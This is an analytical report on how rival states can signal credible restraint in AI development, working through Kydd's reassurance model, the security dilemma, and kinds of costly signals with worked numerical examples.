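# Safe reversible steps and informative costly signals in AI restraint

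## Why rivals doubt each other's restraint on AI

A state exercises restraint on artificial intelligence when it builds or deploys AI more slowly, or on a smaller scale, than it could. It may do so out of caution about the technology, but often a government would hold back only if its main rival did the same. Much then depends on whether the rival believes the restraint it sees. Political scientists use the word reassurance for the attempt to convince a rival that one's intentions are benign. Most of what they know about it comes from navies, missiles and border forts, but the central difficulty also applies to AI. The gestures a government can make safely tend to be ones that a government with bad intentions could make too. In this report, the sender is the state that takes a restraining step, and the receiver is the rival that must judge it.

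### Training runs, compute and leads

The AI models that governments worry about are very large sets of numbers, which developers arrive at by training. Specialized chips run text, images and practice problems through the model, and software adjusts the numbers after each batch so that the model does slightly better next time. One continuous stretch of this work is a training run, and the biggest runs use many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Compute is the computing power used to train a model or to run it afterwards. Engineers measure training compute as the total number of operations, so a run with twice the chips for the same time uses roughly twice the compute.

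A state's lead in AI is the time its rival would need to match what the state's best AI can do today. If the rival would need nine months, the state has a nine-month lead. A state that stops work while its rival continues at the usual pace loses about a month of lead for each month it stops. How much a nine-month lead matters depends on how fast the technology moves and on what the leading state can do with that lead.

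Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the argument that the United States should race to build artificial superintelligence, a system that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The argument assumes that the first state to build one would gain what they call a decisive military advantage. A broader term is decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. In their analysis, a lead in superintelligence would bring military dominance only if two conditions were met. Military capability would have to jump very quickly, since rivals could keep up with slow improvement. The new system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence by making it doubtful that a nuclear power could still retaliate after an attack.

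Katzke and Futerman ask what a rival would do if its leaders believed that either condition would hold, though they do not argue that either will. A government that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to spy on the project, or even to attack the data centers and chip factories before the system exists. American advocates have also given Beijing and Moscow reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 of a coalition of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

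### The security dilemma

This kind of fear can arise even when nobody intends harm. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. People within a country can usually protect themselves without threatening their neighbors, for example by putting bars on their windows. This is harder for states, and Jervis uses the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet big enough to protect its shipping lanes, but a fleet of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Before the First World War, British ministers saw German warships as a threat and their own as a precaution. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British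 naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but German trade and colonies were also at the mercy of British ships, and the Germans knew it.

People rarely see the dilemma from the other side, which makes it worse. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation that claimed the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. Jervis uses the exchange to show that a government that is sure of its own peaceful aims, and sure that everyone else can see them, will mistake a rival's alarm for guilt.

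AI looks like a bad case of the security dilemma. Jervis argued that the dilemma nearly disappears when defensive weapons, such as forts, look different from offensive ones, because peaceful states can then rely on defensive weapons and recognize each other by them. A large training run shows no such difference. A model that can find flaws in software can be used equally well to repair a power grid's computers or to break into them, and an outsider counting chips cannot tell which use the owner intends.

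States that all want the same outcome can still fail to reach it. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if everyone stays at his post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but each will chase a rabbit if he doubts the others enough. Jervis thinks the strongest source of this doubt is the harm a state would suffer if it cooperated alone. A state that could survive a betrayal can wait and see, but a vulnerable one has to act on the first ambiguous sign. He cites the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

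Both camps in the debate over the bomb have recognizable counterparts today in the debate over superintelligence. A sender's exposure is what it stands to lose if its rival exploits its restraint, and people who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage think that loss would be close to total.

### Benign and greedy states

In a stag hunt, all the hunters prefer the stag. A government cannot be sure that its rival prefers cooperation, and the right policy depends on whether it does. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones for this reason. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state. With an insecure state, policymakers have to consider the security dilemma, since a show of strength may only frighten it further.

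For AI restraint, it is useful to distinguish benign states from greedy ones. A benign state prefers mutual restraint to gaining an advantage over a rival that has held back, while a greedy state would use the rival's restraint to gain dominance. Each state knows its own type but has to guess its rival's. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) model this difference as a small game and call greedy states "hostile". Each state either cooperates or defects, which for AI means holding back or racing, and the payoffs are as follows.

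| Outcome for the state | Benign | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It races while the rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back while the rival races | −1 | −1 |

A greedy state races because racing earns it one point more than holding back, whatever the rival does. A benign state's choice depends on its trust, *t*, which is the probability it gives to the rival being benign. If a benign rival would hold back and a greedy one would race, holding back yields 2*t* − (1 − *t*) on average and racing yields *t*. A benign state therefore holds back only if *t* is above one half.

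If exploitation is worse, so that a state that holds back alone gets −9 instead of −1, the same calculation gives a threshold of 90 percent. The state will then race against a rival it thinks is 80 percent likely to be benign, even though its own intentions have not changed.

A rival learns little from watching a state race, because greedy states race and so do benign states that are afraid. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states facing superintelligence would prefer mutual restraint and would race only because they expected others to. They assume that states mainly seek to survive. If that were true of both sides, and both knew it, most of the problem would go away, but neither government can verify the other's motives. Those motives might also change, because, as Jervis adds, leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors. A state that is content today may have different rulers or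 different aims in five years.

### What a promise is worth

A benign government could announce that it seeks no dominance through AI and will hold back if its rival does. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making it. A greedy government has every reason to say the same thing. If the rival believes it and slows down, the greedy government moves from a race, which gives it a payoff of 0, to the outcome it likes best.

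Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the sender is benign. If benign and greedy states would both certainly make the promise, hearing it leaves the estimate at 30 percent. If every benign state but only half of greedy states would make it, the estimate rises to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70), or about 46 percent. The receiver becomes certain only if no greedy state would make it. Neither the wording of the promise nor the sincerity of the person making it affects the calculation.

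Formal models partly support this pessimism. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) describe countries that are unsure whether current military technology favors attack and that get slightly imprecise information about it. Each country may be certain that both are trustworthy, and certain that the other is certain of it. But at some higher level of beliefs about each other's beliefs, they are no longer certain, and in their model that is enough to make both countries defect every time.

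Acharya and Ramsay then let the countries talk before they act. If only one country can send a message, chosen from any finite set, the set of possible outcomes stays the same. If each can send one of two messages, then under some conditions neither has any chance of cooperating. They do not prove that talk is useless in general, and they cite earlier work by Baliga and Sjöström in which talk made cooperation more likely when countries were unsure of each other's costs of arming. A promise may therefore sometimes help, but a government would be unwise to halt an AI program based on a promise alone.

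Yoder and Haynes point out that the countries in Acharya and Ramsay's model can only talk, so the result doesn't cover what they might achieve by giving something up. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to follow through. To reassure a rival, a costly signal must also be less attractive to a greedy state than to a benign one. A cut in arms meets this condition when only the greedy state had planned to use them.

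### Two weeks or a year

A state with a twelve-month lead that wants its rival to slow down with it could pause its largest training run for two weeks. But a greedy state, one bent on dominance, could do the same and still lead by about eleven and a half months. It would even come out ahead if the pause lulled the rival, so the rival has little reason to change its opinion. The state could instead give up the whole year's lead by deleting its best models and standing idle until the rival caught up. A greedy state would be very unlikely to do this, so the rival would gain real evidence of the state's intentions. But a benign state that had misjudged its rival would then have no lead left over a greedy competitor.

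Yoder and Haynes report that offensive realists, scholars who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, see a "Goldilocks problem" in which any signal credible enough to reassure a rival is too dangerous to send. Other scholars, including Andrew Kydd, whose formal model of reassurance Yoder and Haynes set out to test, think some signals are both credible and safe enough to send. The two sides disagree about whether any step is large enough that a greedy state would not take it, yet small enough that a benign state could survive a mistake. With AI, both limits are hard to locate because they depend on how much a one-month lead is worth, and nobody has a settled figure for that.

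Cautious planners prefer steps they can undo because they may be wrong about the rival, and a quick reversal limits the loss to whatever the rival gained in the meantime. Even if they are right today, they may be wrong after the next change of leadership. But the rival can also see that a step is reversible, and knows that a greedy sender would find that just as useful.

In September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI said within days of each other that AI development needs to slow down, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). As company heads, they cannot commit the United States. President Trump played down the calls and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Castillo and Chan (2026) in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. Amodei's essay also asked Washington to keep restricting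 sales of cutting-edge chips to China, so a reader in Beijing could take it for honest caution or for an attempt to lock in an American lead. Two days after the essay appeared, China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

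## How large a step must be to inform, and how large it can safely be

The best-known argument that a state can reassure a rival without endangering itself is a mathematical model in Kydd (2000), *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. It shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. There is then some step that a trustworthy state would take and an untrustworthy one would refuse, and the model can be used to calculate how large that step must be.

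### Kydd's two rounds

Each of the model's two states believes with the same probability, *t*, that the other is benign. In the version Yoder and Haynes set out, the states play the game from the earlier payoff table twice, choosing simultaneously in each round whether to hold back or race. After the first round, each sees what the other did, revises its estimate and chooses again. The rounds differ only in importance, because Kydd multiplies all the first-round payoffs by a factor, called the stake here. A stake of 0.5 means that the first round matters half as much as the second. With AI, the first round might be a single limited step and the second the decision whether to race for superintelligence.

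Suppose each state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other is benign. A greedy state might try mimicry, which means taking a restraining step to pass as benign. In the payoff table, a greedy state loses one point by holding back, whatever its rival does, so here it loses one point times the stake. If the rival is benign and believes the act, it will hold back in the second round, and the greedy state will earn 2 points instead of 0. With a 30 percent chance of meeting a benign rival, that gain is worth 0.6 points on average. A greedy state therefore does better by mimicking if the stake is below 0.6, and by racing from the start if it is above 0.6.

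A benign state that holds back gains a point if its rival is also benign and loses one if its rival is greedy, with both multiplied by the stake. If there is a 30 percent chance that the rival is benign, holding back loses an average of 0.4 times the stake. Mutual restraint in the second round is worth 2 if the rival is benign, or 0.6 on average. A benign state will therefore accept any stake up to 0.6 ÷ 0.4, which is 1.5.

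When trust is 30 percent and the stake is between 0.6 and 1.5, benign states hold back in the first round and greedy states race, so the first move reveals each state's type. Game theorists call this separation. With these payoffs, separation requires a stake between 2*t* and 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*), where *t* is the level of trust. The upper limit is always above the lower one when trust is under 50 percent, and there is no upper limit when trust is 50 percent or more. This range exists because both types lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only greedy states also give up a chance to exploit their rival when they hold back.

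Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, applies similar reasoning to the enlargement of NATO after the Cold War. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had to meet standards before they could join. Only states committed to cooperation would accept such conditions, so a candidate's willingness to meet them was evidence of its commitment.

Yoder and Haynes describe several ways reassurance can fail outside the range. If trust is high and the stake is low, both types hold back in the first round. Greedy states then race in the second, having given up little in the first to catch a benign rival off guard. If trust is low and the stake is high, neither type holds back in either round. If trust and the stake are both low, some greedy states mimic benign ones, and benign states reward apparent restraint only some of the time.

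At any stake, it is also possible that both states will race in both rounds, because each is sure that the other will race whatever happens. Yoder and Haynes follow Kydd in setting this case aside, arguing that sufficiently trusting states would be unlikely to settle on racing when they gain more from cooperating. But two governments that have distrusted each other for decades might well do so.

### Low trust and dangerous mistakes

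Yoder and Haynes quote a 2005 book by Kydd, which concluded that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Distrustful states would need a smaller first step, but the range of suitable steps also narrows as trust falls, and it narrows much further if exploitation is very damaging. The table gives the first-round stake as a percentage of the second-round stake. The middle column uses the payoffs above. In the right-hand column, a state of either type that holds back alone loses nine points instead of one.

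| Trust in the rival | Range if holding back alone costs 1 | Range if it costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 80 to 400 percent | 13.8 to 16.0 percent |
| 30 percent | 60 to 150 percent | 9.1 to 10.0 percent |
| 20 percent | 40 to 67 percent | 5.4 to 5.7 percent |
| 10 percent | 20 to 25 percent | 2.4 to 2.5 percent |

At 10 percent trust and with the milder payoffs, a first step worth 18 percent of the later decision is too small to deter a greedy state, and one worth 27 percent is too dangerous for a benign one. With the harsher payoffs, much smaller steps become informative, because a greedy state that takes the step to look benign may also meet a greedy rival and suffer the same nine-point loss. But this shared risk is now most of what either type stands to lose by taking the step. The gain that only a greedy state gives up is small by comparison, so the two types behave almost alike.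 At 30 percent trust, a planner would have to judge the stakes to within about a tenth, and no government can value AI restraint that precisely.

The result also assumes that states can make the first step as small as they like. If the smallest available step matters as much as the later decision, a benign state will take it only if its trust is at least 25 percent, even with the milder payoffs.

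### A rougher test in months of lead

Kydd's points are hard to apply to a real decision. The test below is this report's simplification and does not appear in Kydd. It leaves out much of the model, but a planner could put rough numbers into it.

A sender is considering a step that costs it *c*. The chance that its rival is benign is *t*. If a benign rival believes that the sender is benign, a benign sender gains *B* and a greedy sender gains *G*. The largest loss the sender can bear is *R*. The step separates the types, and the sender can tolerate it, if

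*tG* < *c* ≤ the smaller of *tB* and *R*.

The test multiplies both gains by *t* because only a benign rival will respond to reassurance by holding back. A greedy rival will race whatever it believes about the sender. A greedy sender can therefore expect to gain *tG* from mimicry, so it will be deterred by a step that would lose it more than this. Likewise, *tB* is the largest loss a benign sender would accept. *R* has to be a separate limit because a step can be worthwhile on average and still ruin the sender if it goes badly.

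In a hypothetical example, a state has a nine-month lead and believes it needs at least three months to be safe. It can bear to lose six, so *R* is 6. It thinks its rival is as likely to be benign as greedy, so *t* is 0.5. Being believed would be worth as much as 20 extra months of lead to a benign state, because it would escape a race it never wanted, but only 8 to a greedy one. A greedy sender can then expect to gain 4 months from mimicry. A benign sender would be willing to give up 10 months but can bear to lose only 6. The step must therefore use up more than 4 months of lead and no more than 6. If the rival kept working at its usual pace, a five-month halt would qualify, while two weeks would be far too short to inform the rival and a year far too long to be safe.

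The answer depends heavily on *R*. If the state needed a reserve of six months instead of three, it could safely lose only three, and no step would be both convincing and safe. Greater trust in the rival can also leave no such step. If *t* rises to 0.8, a greedy sender can expect to gain 6.4 months from mimicry, because the rival is more likely to respond, and that is more than the sender can safely give up. A benign sender might still hold back, but its restraint would no longer show that it was benign. If *t* falls to 0.2, a suitable step gives up between 1.6 and 4 months, which is in line with Kydd's advice that distrustful states should start smaller.

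If the odds are even again but a greedy state would gain 14 months from being believed, instead of 8, it could expect to gain 7 months from mimicry. A convincing step would then have to set the sender back more than 7 months. The sender can bear a loss of only 6, so no step works.

### Why greed affects the cost and the gain

In the example so far, a lost month hurts every sender equally. Economists who study signals usually assume that a signal hurts some senders more than others. In the textbook chapter *Signalling*, workers get an education to show an ability that employers cannot observe directly. The signal works because education is less of a burden for able workers than for less able ones.

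A restraining step can work in the same way if a greedy state values its lead more than a benign one does. Suppose that each lost month hurts a greedy state twice as much. A 3.5-month delay then hurts it as much as a 7-month delay would hurt a benign state, which cancels all it could gain by mimicry. Steps of 3.5 to 6 months are then again both informative and safe.

Losing a month of lead probably matters less to a benign state than to a greedy one. A benign state wants a lead as insurance, and once it has enough to feel safe, another month adds little. A greedy state wants the lead to dominate its rivals, and every lost month lowers its chances. A benign state may also want to move slowly for its own reasons, such as fear of accidents, in which case it would have given up some of those months anyway.

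But ambition also makes deception more rewarding. When a rival relaxes, dominance becomes easier to achieve, which matters most to the state that most wants it. If greed doubles both the harm from losing a month and the gain from being believed, the two effects cancel out. In the example, *G* would rise from 14 to 28. A greedy sender could expect to gain the equivalent of 14 months from mimicry and lose the equivalent of only 12 by taking the largest step the benign sender could bear, so it would take the step.

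The disagreement about reassurance is therefore partly about technology. Someone who expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage must set *G* very high, since successful deception could win lasting dominance, and *R* low, because falling behind could be irreversible. Both changes shrink the range, possibly to nothing. Someone who expects military uses of AI to develop slowly enough for a state that falls behind to catch up will set *G* lower and *R* higher, and may find that the range is wide.

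*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) reports a consistent finding from formal models that the greediest states do not mimic. They want the prize so badly that they pursue it at once, even if this provokes damaging opposition. In the terms of the test, the harm they suffer from delay outweighs the gain from deception. The states most likely to mimic are those greedy enough to exploit a rival later and patient enough to wait.

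A rising state has particularly strong reasons to wait before pressing its demands. Yoder points out that rivals can still hold it back while it is weak, so it does well to cooperate until it is stronger. This makes its cooperation hard for rivals to interpret. In the early 2000s, China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but some American observers noted that even a China with such plans would have cooperated to avoid containment and keep growing. Washington remained uncertain and hedged by competing with China. A state closing the gap in AI would face similar incentives, especially if its rival could slow it by withholding chips.

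The receiver can reduce these incentives. Yoder suggests that it might maintain a limited form of containment whatever the sender does. Even a greedy state that passed as benign would then meet some opposition, so it would gain less from mimicry. Suppose this lowers *G* from 14 months to 10, and *B* from 20 to 16. A greedy sender could then expect to gain 5 months from mimicry. A step that sets the sender back between 5 and 6 months would separate the types, which no step could do before. However, a benign sender would also face opposition that it had done nothing to deserve.

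### When some greedy states mimic

A step will often separate the two types only partly, because greedy states differ in how much they would gain and a sender can only guess those amounts. In the example, where a lost month harms both types equally, a six-month step deters every greedy state with a *G* below 12, but any that would gain more will still take the step. To weigh the step as evidence, the receiver therefore needs to know how common such states are.

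Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the receiver's estimate that the sender is benign after seeing the step. Let *p* be the receiver's initial estimate, and *m* the share of greedy states that would mimic benign ones by taking the step. If every benign state would take it, the new estimate should be *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*). Suppose *p* is 0.3. If half of greedy states would mimic, the estimate rises to about 0.46, the same as for a promise that half of them would make. If only a tenth would mimic, it rises to about 0.81.

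A more exposed receiver needs more persuasion, so a sacrifice that satisfies one rival could fail to persuade a more vulnerable one. With the milder payoffs, the threshold for holding back is 50 percent, so an estimate of 46 percent falls just short and 81 percent is ample. For a receiver that starts at 30 percent, the step succeeds under these payoffs if fewer than about 43 percent of greedy states would mimic it. With the harsher payoffs, the threshold is 90 percent, and the step succeeds only if fewer than one greedy state in twenty would mimic it.

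A larger step does not always provide better evidence, because it may also deter benign states. Suppose a step is so large that only half of benign states would take it, while a tenth of greedy states still would. If the sender takes it, the receiver's estimate that the sender is benign rises from 30 percent to 68 percent, less than the 81 percent it would reach if every benign state took part. If the sender declines, the estimate should fall only to 19 percent, because half of benign states would also decline.

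Refusing a small step reveals more about a state than taking it does. If every benign state could easily take the step, then a state that refuses must be greedy. Governments rarely know enough to draw such a firm conclusion, but a modest proposal can still be useful because it shows who refuses.

### Whether a revealing step must be a dangerous one

So far we have treated *R* as a fixed limit and asked whether a convincing step can fit under it. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that actions that demonstrate a state's peaceful motives will often make it more vulnerable to aggressors. A government cannot assume that it will find a step that requires a large sacrifice but carries little danger, because the sacrifice is often the added vulnerability.

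Montgomery disputes the view, held by many scholars, that military technology is most favorable to reassurance when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones and have the advantage over them. When defense has the advantage, even states with aggressive plans have reason to adopt defensive weapons, so the choice reveals little. States also have to make large concessions to prove their intentions, because a greedy state loses little by giving up a few offensive weapons if its attacks would probably fail anyway.

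Montgomery does allow an exception when offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. A state can then reveal its motives by choosing only defensive weapons, which gives up a real chance to attack but still lets it protect itself. He illustrates his argument with the naval race between Britain and Germany, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms policies.

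AI does not currently meet the first of those conditions, at least when a rival can see only the size of a training run. A state that forgoes the run gives up both offensive power and protection, and an observer cannot tell the two losses apart. Montgomery's exception might apply to some narrower kind of AI work that outsiders could recognize as defensive, but it is of little use to a state that signals restraint through a general slowdown.

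Yoder adds that a sender that gives up forces to reassure one rival also has fewer to defend itself against other countries. A state that slows its AI work to reassure its main rival will likewise lose ground to every other state with a serious AI program, so its *R* has to allow for all of them. Agreements can create the same exposure. According to Yoder, an arms control agreement reveals benign motives only if its terms favor the receiver, since a greedy state would gladly sign one that improved its own position.

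### The offensive realists' objection

Offensive realists go further than Montgomery. Their "Goldilocks" objection, as Yoder and Haynes present it, is that when states feel insecure, restraint is too dangerous even for benign ones, and when exploitation is difficult or unlikely, greedy states can safely show restraint too, so it proves nothing. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, says that offensive realists regard signaling through military posture as "a doomed hope". Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, is similarly bleak, arguing that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete.

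Each part of the offensive realist case is true of some steps in Kydd's model, but the two parts apply to steps of different sizes. As the stake rises from zero, greedy states stop taking the step before benign ones do, because they are also giving up a chance to exploit. Only benign states will take steps between those two points. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states. They think it may still describe how some leaders behave, since people who played the game in a laboratory reassured each other less often than the model predicts.

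Yoder has since become more cautious, arguing that earlier models made assumptions that exaggerate how easy reassurance is. Some left out shifts in power, and with them the incentive for a rising state to behave well until it is strong. He still rejects the claim that reassurance is effectively impossible, and notes that partly credible signals are often available even when power is shifting.

Kydd's side has the stronger logical argument, but the offensive realists may still be right about many actual decisions on AI. Kydd's guarantee requires states to choose a step of exactly the right size, which they can do only if they know roughly what is at stake for each type. The model also lacks a separate limit like *R*. Its benign state will accept any loss if the average payoff is high enough, whereas a real government may refuse a favorable bet if losing could lead to its subjugation. Once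 such a limit applies, there may be no step that is both large enough to inform and small enough to be safe, as when a greedy state would gain 14 months from being believed and the sender could safely lose only 6.

A sender therefore needs to know how far its estimates could be wrong before a step stops working. In the original example, with even odds that the rival is benign, a five-month step lies in the middle of the range. It deters greedy states as long as *G* is below 10 months, and the sender can bear it as long as *R* is at least 5. The sender estimated *G* at 8 months and *R* at 6. If a greedy state's gain is a quarter larger than estimated, the step will fail to distinguish greedy states from benign ones. If the sender has overestimated its own safe loss by more than a month, the step will exceed what it can safely lose.

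## Kinds of cost, and whether a signal must be irreversible

So far, this report has measured the cost of a restraining step in lost months, regardless of what the sender gave up or how easily it could start again. A signal can also cost a government in other ways, some of which are easier to reverse than others. Cost and irreversibility are separate properties, so a step can show good intent even if the sender can undo it.

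A government that halts its largest training run can restart it as long as the chips and staff are still there. The halt is still costly, because restarting after five months does not bring back the lost lead. A government that destroys its only copy of a three-year-old model can never recover it, but loses almost nothing if its newer models are better at everything. A greedy state would gladly destroy the old model but might well refuse the halt.

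According to Yoder, a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender, but it need not cost an honest one anything. This requirement does not rule out reversible signals. Irreversibility matters because it can commit the sender. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits the political scientist James Fearon with separating signaling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. A state signals when its actions reveal what it wants, and commits when it changes what will be in its interest later. A five-month halt may reveal that a state is benign today, but the state could still change course in the sixth month. If changing course would now do the state severe harm, its rival can worry less about what it will want by then.

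### Four ways to pay

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) described two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they do not follow through, for example because voters would punish them. They sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) observed that a sender bears sunk costs immediately, whatever it does next, but bears tied-hands costs later and only if it breaks its word.

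Two other combinations are possible. Installment costs come later, whatever the sender does. Reducible costs come now, but the sender can recover some or all of them by keeping its word. In a 2023 CSET report, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four kinds of cost to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example in AI | How easily the sender can undo the step | What the sender risks |
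|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to stay below a training limit | Easily, if it accepts the penalty | A penalty for racing even if the rival races first |
| Sunk | At the start | Large facilities for testing models | It can close them but not recover the money | A wasted outlay |
| Installment | For as long as the policy lasts | A halt in training, or continuing inspection of data centers | At any time, unless stopping costs more than continuing | Losses that grow every month |
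| Reducible | At the start, with a refund for keeping its word | AI chips placed in a third country, which may seize them after a breach | Only by forfeiting the deposit | Seizure on a false charge |

Tying hands works only if somebody would punish the sender for breaking its promise. Where that holds, it looks ideal for reassurance, because a benign sender that keeps its promise is never punished. Yoder doubts that voters who distrust a rival would punish a leader for breaking a promise to it, and cites experiments in which audiences punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite a survey experiment by Takei with more encouraging results. Allies might also punish a breach, but only if the sender needs them and they could credibly threaten to leave.

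CSET's examples of sunk costs include licensing requirements for AI algorithms and big investments in testing facilities. Neither seems likely to deter a greedy state. A government that hopes to dominate its rivals with AI needs models that work, so it would probably build the testing facilities anyway.

Real signals often mix several kinds of cost. Quek's example is a nuclear base that the United States builds abroad to show that it will defend the host country. Construction is a sunk cost. Upkeep, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year, is an installment cost. Some installment costs are effectively irrevocable because stopping would be more expensive than continuing. Others depend on the sender choosing to keep paying, so the receiver has to discount them.

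A halt in training is mostly a revocable installment. Three months into a promised twelve-month halt, the sender has given up three months of lead and only promised to give up nine more. Quek notes that a revocable installment may need a tied-hands cost to support it. For instance, a government might pass a law that fines companies for restarting early.

Reducible costs are easier to find for threats than for promises. A state that builds bomb shelters pays for them up front but recovers some of their value if war comes, which makes its threat to fight more believable. For a promise of restraint, the state would have to recover the cost by keeping the peace, and this would help reassure a rival only if a greedy state would not recover it too. One of CSET's examples is investment in AI models that are easier to interpret. Such models may repay their cost by being more reliable, but a greedy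 state would get the same benefit.

Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened war over a piece of territory at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
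|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Except for reducible costs, a low cost was no more convincing than none. This suggests that token gestures may not persuade, although the participants were members of the public judging a threat rather than officials judging a promise. Comparisons between the rows are less reliable because the wording alone may have shifted the ratings by more than a point. At zero cost, all four scenarios describe the same threat, yet the ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45.

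Governments may also be unwilling to bind themselves. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on commitments during and since the Cold War, argues that states avoid tying their hands even when it would make their threats more credible, because they want to stay free to avoid "the wrong war". The equivalent fear with AI would be having to honor a halt while a rival raced ahead. Any proposal that depends on irreversible restraint has to overcome that reluctance.

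### A promise about using AI

Patell and Guest examine these costs in the most detail for cases where the prize is a decisive strategic advantage. They study a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if its systems made this easy. They explicitly leave aside promises to build AI more slowly or not to build it at all. A government could keep the promise they study while building AI as fast as it can, so their conclusions apply only partly to restraint in building AI.

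Patell and Guest want to reduce the danger of preventive war, in which a rival attacks before the United States can gain overwhelming power. They therefore see reassurance as a way for the United States to protect itself, not as a favor to its adversaries.

One of the two obstacles identified is the power shift problem, which is that a signal sent today has to hold in a future where the sender is much stronger. A penalty of $100 billion is large now, but it might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied several times over. Reputation could lose its force too, because states usually punish each other in later dealings, and a dominant state may no longer care about those.

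The type shift problem is that a benign state may become greedy. Jervis worried that this could happen through a change of leadership, but the same officials might also become more ambitious once dominance was within reach. Their past conduct would be a poor guide to how they would act then, because nobody has ever held that much power.

### Why a greedy state will pay more

The appendices describe a three-stage game. The sender is either restrained or aggressive (roughly, benign or greedy) and chooses a signal that costs *m*. The receiver sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side *c*. If the receiver does not start a war, the sender gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploitation is worth *V* to a greedy sender and nothing to a benign one, and it hurts the receiver more than war would. The four kinds of cost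 give a greedy sender different payoffs.

| Kind of cost | The receiver attacks | The sender exploits its advantage | The sender refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −*c* | *V* − *m* | 0 |
| Sunk | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | −*m* |
| Installment | −*c* | *V* − *m* | −*m* |
| Reducible | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | 0 |

Suppose that any sender would lose 20 in a war and that a greedy one would gain 50 from dominance. A benign sender would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war, while a greedy sender would accept up to 70 because it would also gain dominance. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the greedy sender would therefore deter the benign one too, and a sacrifice of 40 would, if anything, suggest greed. The same holds for installment costs, so neither kind of cost can separate the types, whatever its size.

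Tying hands and reducible costs do better because the sender can avoid or recover them by refraining. If a greedy sender would gain 50 points by exploiting, a penalty of 60 will deter it but a penalty of 40 will not. When the penalty is large enough, both types send the same signal and refrain, so the receiver learns nothing about the sender's type but doesn't need to know it.

These two kinds of cost can also separate the types, but only in the odd case where a greedy sender would rather face the preventive war than leave its advantage unused. With these numbers, leaving the advantage unused would have to cost the greedy sender at least 20, and the penalty for exploitation would have to be at least 70.

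This result can be reconciled with the pattern Yoder reports, in which the greediest states do not mimic. In Patell and Guest's game, the sender has nothing to seize until the advantage arrives, so even the greediest state has a reason to wait.

### Does the result hold for a slowdown?

The game assumes that a signal of a given size hurts both types equally. A particular sacrifice might hurt a greedy state more, as with lost months of lead. With the numbers above, it would have to hurt the greedy state more than 3.5 times as much for any sunk cost to separate the types. If dominance were worth 1,000 instead of 50, that threshold would rise to 51 times. This supports Patell and Guest's view that costs which only convey information work poorly when the prize is enormous.

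Two other assumptions of the game fit a slowdown less well. In the game, a sender that gives no signal faces certain attack, so mimicry looks attractive to almost any sender. A state that refuses to slow its AI work would more often face a continued race, which a greedy state might expect to win. The sender in the game also gains its decisive advantage however costly its signal was, whereas losing months of work makes a state less likely to gain that advantage.

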